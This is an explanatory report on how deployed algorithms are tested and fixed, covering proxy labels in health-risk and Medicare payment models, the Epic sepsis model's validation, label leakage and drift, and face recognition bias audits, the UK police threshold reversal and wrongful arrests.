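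They prove that in models where the extra input has a linear effect, developers should leave it out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. In the paper's 2023 preprint, they dropped inputs from a cost model built on data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, and found that this can make the selection of patients more accurate and more equitable. But the rule is hard to apply when nobody can measure the true outcome, because developers then have to guess how the input relates to it.

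### A fairer calculator for children's infections

UTICalc, a calculator for doctors, shows why a better fairness score may not mean better results for patients. It estimates the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. Getting a urine sample quickly from a child this young requires inserting a tube called a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable. The calculator recommends doing this if the risk is at least 2%. The 2018 version used race as an input. The 2022 version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection.

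Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions on 292 children. The gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points. These figures are imprecise because the sample was small, but the improvement was statistically significant.

To estimate what this meant for the children, the researchers mapped out the possible results of each decision, such as an infection that staff miss or one that resists antibiotics. They gave each result a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) and calculated

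expected utility = sum over all results of [ probability of the result × its utility ].

It was practically the same with the old version (0.9504) and the new one (0.9499). The difference in expected utility between the two groups shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but this could be due to chance. The new version did change individual recommendations. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among the 180 others, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

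The utilities, however, came from medical bills. An infection that staff miss at first counts as $1,804, for two emergency visits and antibiotics, while one they find and cure straight away counts as about $1,328. The child's pain and any lasting kidney damage count only through these bills. Anderson and colleagues set out to measure outcomes instead of predictions, but they too used cost as a proxy for health. Their calculation shows that a fairness measure can improve a great deal while estimated outcomes barely change, but it doesn't show whether the new version is better for children.

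### Correcting payments instead of labels

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers to cover many of its members. The payment formula predicts each person's spending from past data, so it also reflects unequal access to care. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) kept spending as the label and adjusted the predictions, using records of 4.4 million people.

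They first estimated how much more each minority group would spend if its members used care as much as similar White people did. For Black people, this came to $518 a year. One method then searched for the most accurate formula that would raise the group's average payment by this amount. A simpler method added the amount to each person's payment and reduced payments for White people to keep the total the same.

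Both methods reached the targets with almost no loss of accuracy. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the adjusted versions fell short of that by less than 0.1 percentage points. The loss was bound to be small, because spending varies so much between individuals (the standard deviation was $18,581) that shifting a group's payments by about $500 could hardly affect this measure.

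Reitsma and colleagues did not study whether insurers would spend the extra money on care for these groups, or whether anyone's health would improve. They also warn that the formula relies on diagnoses, which doctors may miss more often in minority patients. The same problem could affect a model that predicts chronic conditions, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

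### Thirty-five studies of bias mitigation

The lack of evidence from patients is typical of research on bias mitigation (changing a model's data, training or threshold to reduce differences between groups). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Thirty reported that their method worked, three that it didn't, and two that it had no effect.

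All 35 used past data, and none tested its method in a real clinical setting, so they could not show what happened to patients after a hospital adopted the repaired model.

The success rate is also hard to interpret. Each study judged success by its own standard, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. A method can look good on one fairness measure and bad on another, a conflict Amsterdam later faced with its welfare-fraud model. The review's classifications are also questionable, because it counts the study by Obermeyer and colleagues among the two with no effect, although changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top-risk group.

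Only three of the 35 studies changed the outcome the model was trained to predict. That is surprisingly few if wrong labels are as common as Obermeyer et al. found. Most of the other methods keep the same label, so they could make a cost model equally accurate for every group without making it better at finding sick people.

The audit reaches level 4 because it examined scores and enrolment at a hospital that was using the system. The evidence for the repairs reaches only level 3 (simulated decisions). Researchers found the fault and worked with the manufacturer on a fix, but more than four years later it was still unclear whether hospitals were using the new version.

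## Sepsis alerts and monitoring a model in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for a hospice, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Early treatment with antibiotics improves the chance of survival, but the first signs are vague. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems at risk.

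Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the electronic record system sold by the company Epic. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

A total of −3 gives a risk of about 5%, and an item that adds 1 to the total raises the risk to about 12%. The software repeats the calculation every 15 or 20 minutes and shows the result as a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

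### The first independent test

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, which means the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it roughly four times out of five. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They got an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

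At the hospital's own threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and flagged 18% of all stays, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. The raw counts give these figures for every 1,000 stays:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |

The model flagged 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and raised false alarms about 159 others. Most of the 22 gained little from the alert because doctors gave them timely antibiotics anyway. In the whole study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 per 1,000 stays.

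Those 183 patients are 7% of everyone with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth (183 of about 870) of the patients whom doctors failed to treat in time, the group that most needed an alert.

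Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. The company also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which is the same at every threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%.

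Epic and Singh's team also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

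Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no single accepted definition, and that the international definition it has since adopted did not exist when it built the first model. That explains the choice of label, but a hospital wants to find the cases its doctors haven't yet recognised, and a label based on doctors' actions leaves out many of those cases.

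### Alerts that followed the doctors

The model's inputs included the antibiotics a patient had received. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by reflecting that suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on it. The study evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions. Each stay's score was its highest remaining prediction.

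| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's predictions before that point were no better than guessing.

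Another cause of this drop is that less information is available early in a stay. The typical record of a patient with sepsis held 22 orders when the first sign of suspicion appeared and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied mainly on vital signs, nurses' assessments and medical history. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so perhaps 9 of the 15 points that Epic's model lost came from the harder task of predicting early and the other 6 from its reliance on what doctors had done.

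An order also doesn't always mean that the doctor suspects sepsis. A doctor may request a lactate test as a precaution and not think of sepsis for hours, in which case an alert could help. But the study shows that hospitals should check when a model makes its correct predictions as well as how many it makes.

### Better in some hospitals than others

As with the chest X-ray models, performance depended on the hospital. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people.

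*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with 922,754 encounters and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance (the measure of disagreement was 99.7%). The average therefore gives a hospital little idea of how well the model will work there, so the hospital has to test it on its own patients.

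### Watching for drift

A model that passes a local test can still get worse later, a problem known as drift. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives examples. When the United States changed its system of diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately became more than 20% more or less common. New federal codes and payment categories for sepsis increased recorded cases of severe sepsis 2.8-fold almost overnight. The meaning of the label would therefore have changed for a model trained on billing data, without any change in the patients.

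They recommend that hospitals set up a committee to oversee their models and give frontline staff a way to report odd behaviour. In practice, monitoring could work like this:

1. Run the model silently at first, without showing staff its scores, and record what is normal. Useful figures include the average value of each input and the share of patients above the threshold.
2. Track the same figures every week. Inputs and alerts are available immediately, but accuracy and calibration have to wait until the diagnoses are known.
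3. Compare each new figure with the baseline. A common rule is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations from the baseline average.
4. Look for the cause, such as a software update that changed how the records store a test result, a new treatment or a new kind of patient.
5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause. Staff can correct the data feed, recalibrate the scores or retrain the model. If the alerts are doing more harm than good in the meantime, they can switch it off.

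In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model around the arrival of COVID-19, with at most one per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for selected weeks, numbered from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
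| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

The rule in step 3 can be tried on these data. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore

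9.0% + 3 × 0.43% ≈ 10.3%.

The share passed this limit one week after the week of the first case. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change later. That number averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, which puts its limit at about 1,047, and it didn't pass that limit until the third week because there were fewer patients on the wards. This calculation was made in hindsight, and figures from a single hospital would vary more than the total for 24.

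Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. It did so after nurses complained that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable, Singh recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*.

The surge could have happened without the model becoming less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have warranted an alert. Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were right. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. A pause can therefore make sense before anyone knows whether the model has become less accurate. But it also does harm if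 some of the lost alerts would have led to earlier treatment, and a hospital can't estimate that harm without checking the alerts' accuracy.

A model's accuracy is harder to monitor once staff act on its alerts. Common definitions of sepsis require a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, a useful alert can also count as false.

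### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and it uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new model to its own patients. To compare the sites fairly, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

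| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. It also depended less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before they ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site.

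False alarms remained common, at roughly three to seven for every correct alert. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The model produces no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A hospital would have to catch those patients another way.

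In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores.

| Definition | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Based on Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 |
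| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

This supports Epic's argument that the definition matters, since changing only the definition moved the AUC by 0.09. The researchers also recalculated accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no drift. Their results for early predictions were less reassuring than those from the four health systems. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

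The way researchers count predictions can matter more than the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the researchers found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every correct one. But a nurse receives alerts hour by hour and doesn't know which score will be the highest. When the researchers checked every hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one.

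The Boston hospitals had not tuned the model to their patients, which probably explains part of the poor result. With tuned versions, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for predictions over eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce the alert burden, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In Boston, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUC further, to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the mute can then suppress a later, correct alert. The result comes from a single health system, but a hospital should still test its muting rule along with the model.

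### A second model in a new place

Duke Health in North Carolina developed its own model, Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at another health system, Summa Health. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, so the model generalized far better than Epic's first version had.

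Emergency departments are an easier setting, however. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.90 there and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch also had to detect a rare condition, and averaged across alert thresholds, only about 18% to 25% of its alerts would be correct. The high AUC shows the model ranks patients well, but staff would still have to deal with many false alarms.

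### Whether patients do better

None of these validations measured whether the alerts saved lives. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner with the model.

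A small randomised trial gives stronger evidence for one way of using the first version. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied 598 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland. For half of them, chosen at random, the software displayed a warning from Epic's model in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the other patients. Over the following four weeks, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. This is consistent with the finding about label leakage, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment if it notifies a pharmacist who can prepare the drugs.

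The best-known result comes from a different model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

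All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly when the infection is obvious and easy to treat, and slowly when the case is puzzling or the ward is overstretched. These differences could raise the death rate among the slow responses even if the alert had no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that appear in the records. The analysis also leaves out patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm.

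The SCREEN trial (Arabi et al., 2024) avoided this problem by introducing the alert at different times, in random order, on 45 wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, with 60,055 patients. The alert used no machine learning and appeared when a patient met two of three conditions: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower than on wards without the alert, with a margin of error from 7% to 23%. Staff also tested lactate and ordered fluids more often after an alert, which is consistent with the alerts changing their behaviour.

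The trial overlapped with the pandemic, which complicates comparisons between earlier and later months. Patients on wards with the alert also needed emergency resuscitation teams and new dialysis more often, which is hard to explain if the alert simply improved care. Still, the trial is the strongest evidence here that a sepsis alert can prevent deaths. It doesn't show that a machine learning model would prevent more, because the comparison wards had no visible alert. A hospital that already uses a simple rule would need a trial comparing the model with that rule.

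Sepsis alerts have evidence at level 5, measured outcomes for patients, but the large randomised result is for a rule that any nurse could apply by hand. For Epic's first version, the level 5 evidence comes from one small trial in an emergency department. The second version has good evidence at level 2 and some at level 4, from hospitals where it was already running. Outside tests exposed the first version's faults and Epic built a better model, so the process from finding faults to reducing harm went further here than it did for the health-risk score. It remained incomplete because more than 100 organisations were still using the old version three years later.

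## Face recognition: from public audits to police searches

Outside tests also prompted several companies to improve software that analyses faces. One type guesses a person's sex or age from a photograph. Another, face recognition, compares photographs to judge whether they show the same person, and police use it to identify people in security camera footage. Progress on one type doesn't guarantee progress on the other. The best-known public audits examined software that guesses sex, while the wrongful arrests followed errors in face recognition.

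### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. Each product labelled a face as male or female. People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one common test collection and 86% of another, so a product could do badly on darker skin and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker skin using a six-point scale from dermatology.

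Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of the three, at 6.3%. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but mislabelled 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women appeared in 21% of the photographs but accounted for about 56 of the product's roughly 80 errors.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

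| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates similar to those of the three audited companies a year earlier. The audit therefore probably caused at least part of the improvement.

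The comparison doesn't show how large that part was. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they might also have improved, from an even worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, and those named first weren't chosen at random. Because the second test used the same 1,270 photographs, a company could have tuned its product to do well on them. IBM's remaining error rate of 17% suggests that publicity alone didn't guarantee that a company would fully fix its product.

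Amazon objected that the audit had tested face analysis, whereas police use face recognition. The distinction is real, but it does not excuse a product that mislabelled almost a third of darker-skinned women. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software and IBM left the market. The audits had added to the pressure on both companies. The withdrawals may have prevented some wrongful arrests, but they did not make any algorithm more accurate.

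### What government tests found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs its own tests of face recognition. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. They measured how often an algorithm wrongly matched two different people and how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person.

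With many algorithms, wrong matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. These errors were generally most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, and more common for women than for men. Missed matches differed much less between groups. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates of wrong matches for East Asian faces, which suggests the training data cause part of the problem. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller differences between groups, and a few had none that the researchers could detect in searches of a large database.

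Even leading products still have large differences in error rates between groups. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, the system that performed best in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women older than 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are the extremes among many groups, so the typical gap is smaller. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute rates. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of men in ten million, a rate 358 times as high is about one pair of women in 28,000. That rate may be harmless when a phone checks one face against its owner's, but a police search makes millions of comparisons.

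### How a search of custody photos works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that British police took of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the current algorithm, which comes from a company called Cognitec. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes face recognition as estimating how similar two faces are. A search has five steps:

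1. An officer takes an image of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and sends it to a trained operator.
2. The software converts the face into a list of numbers. Its training adjusts the conversion so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists.
3. It compares this list with the list for every custody photograph and gives each pair a similarity score.
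4. It returns photographs that score above the threshold.
5. The operator compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it along with the other evidence.

One common similarity score, for lists *a* and *b*, is

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (length of *a* × length of *b*),

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The score is 1 when the two lists are in exact proportion and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Lighting, age and camera angle change the numbers, so two pictures of one person rarely score 1, and two people who look alike can score quite high. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates, but it also removes the right person when the picture is poor.

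The size of the database matters because every extra photograph is another chance of a wrong match. If the chance that a comparison goes wrong is *f*, and the database holds *N* photographs of other people, then

chance of at least one wrong match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

In a database of 19 million photographs, with one false match per billion comparisons, about 2% of searches would return at least one wrong person. With one false match per hundred million, about 17% would. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true because the database can hold several photographs of the same person.

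Custody photographs vary in quality too. Paul Wiles, then the government's biometrics commissioner, warned in 2017 that this created a risk of "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test the algorithm. The NPL is Britain's national measurement institute. When someone's photograph is not in the database, a correct search returns nobody, and the false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one person. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2025) gives these rates at one of the lower threshold settings:

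| Person in the searched image | False positive identification rate | Expected false results per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |

The average for Black people combines very different rates for men (0.4%) and women (9.9%). A rate of 9.9% means 99 false results per 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database.

The Home Office published these figures in December 2025, but police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed these events from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation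 by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a useful tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

The complaint should be taken seriously, because some of the lost matches were surely correct. If the false positive rate in real searches was 5.5%, the laboratory's figure for Black people, at most 55 of every 1,000 searches would have returned only wrong people. At least 505 of the 560 searches with a possible match would then have included the right person. Only 140 searches produced any match at the higher threshold, so police would have lost at least 365 correct leads per 1,000 searches. The true loss may be much smaller, since blurred camera images can produce more false matches than test images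 do, and the Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold police were using.

Police could have measured the loss by taking a sample of old searches, using the finished investigations to find out which matches were correct, and counting how many correct and incorrect matches each threshold removed in each group. Wilding and Boffey report no such count. The council reversed the change based on the number of leads, which includes incorrect matches.

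The forces' preference also shifted the harm from errors onto people who had no say in the decision. An officer gains from each extra lead and loses a little time on a bad one, while the person wrongly identified may face questioning or arrest. Even the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not heard about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

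### The people who check the matches

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions. It says in its summary that operators and investigators must examine every match by eye and look for other evidence before they act, and that this reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. It also reports that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. After the tests, police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these checks.

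Human review reduces errors but won't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If reviewers rejected 90% of the false results for every group, the expected number per 1,000 searches would fall from 55 to 5.5 for Black people and from 0.4 to 0.04 for White people. Black people would still be about 140 times as likely to become a false lead. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting wrong matches for Black faces, but psychologists have repeatedly found that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own.

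The checking itself is also difficult, because the software picks out strangers who look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a passport office's face recognition system. Participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Training can therefore help, but reminding ordinary operators to look carefully is unlikely to bring them to the specialists' level.

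In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in *Police forces and National Crime Agency must improve oversight of retrospective facial recognition* that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough further checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of the reason. Some forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

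The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Before the threshold changed in 2024, the figure was 56%, though the two figures may not cover the same searches. In August 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the data regulator's audits of five forces also found weaker compliance for searches of stored images.

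These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's defence, but they don't show how often a skipped check led to an arrest. Nobody can find that out for searches that police failed to record.

### A replacement that is not yet in use

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the NPL has tested it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests states that police can use the algorithm with high accuracy at settings where its performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it in live operations early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year.

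Police forces were still waiting for the new algorithm in November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), they can start adopting it "from next year". The announcement describes the algorithm as "without bias", which goes further than the test summary, whose result applies only to certain settings. The summary also allows police to consider changing those settings nationally. If forces again find they get too few leads, they could lower the threshold and bring back some differences between groups.

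The government plans a law that might prevent this. It would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked important details, including who would judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). A test before purchase would not have prevented the 2024 reversal. To prevent a similar one, the watchdog would need to control the threshold, or at least learn of any change and see its effect on each group.

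Most of the benefits ministers cite for face recognition come from its live form, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in six months, and the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the previous year. The announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras, so the fall in crime may have had other causes. It also does not cover the benefits of searching custody photographs, a different use with a different algorithm.

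### Wrongful arrests

As of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match. The two reporters also describe a live-camera case in which the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

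In early 2026 the Guardian reported that British police had arrested a Southampton software engineer of South Asian heritage and held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. A face recognition search had matched him to camera footage of the burglar. The force said that officers had also compared the images themselves, so the human check the Home Office relies on had failed too.

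Most of the known cases are American. The Washington Post counted eight by January 2025, and most of those arrested were Black. The true number is probably higher, because US police often don't tell defendants that a face search led to them.

In the first case to become public, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A search using a dim still from the shop's camera had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams, but only as the ninth candidate. Police put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

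Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. After a face recognition search, the victim had picked her from a line-up that used a police photograph taken eight years earlier. Nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face recognition search and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described and his phone's location data placed him miles away.

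In each of these American cases, police treated the line-up as confirmation of the match, but the two pieces of evidence were not independent. If the witness guesses, an innocent suspect in a six-person line-up has about a one in six chance of being picked. The chance is much higher if software chose that suspect from millions of people for looking like the culprit, because the witness is then comparing the same features the software compared. An alibi, a fingerprint or a difference in height would have been a better test. The Washington Post concluded that basic police work of this kind could have cleared most of the eight before their arrest.

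### Whether better algorithms or rules would help

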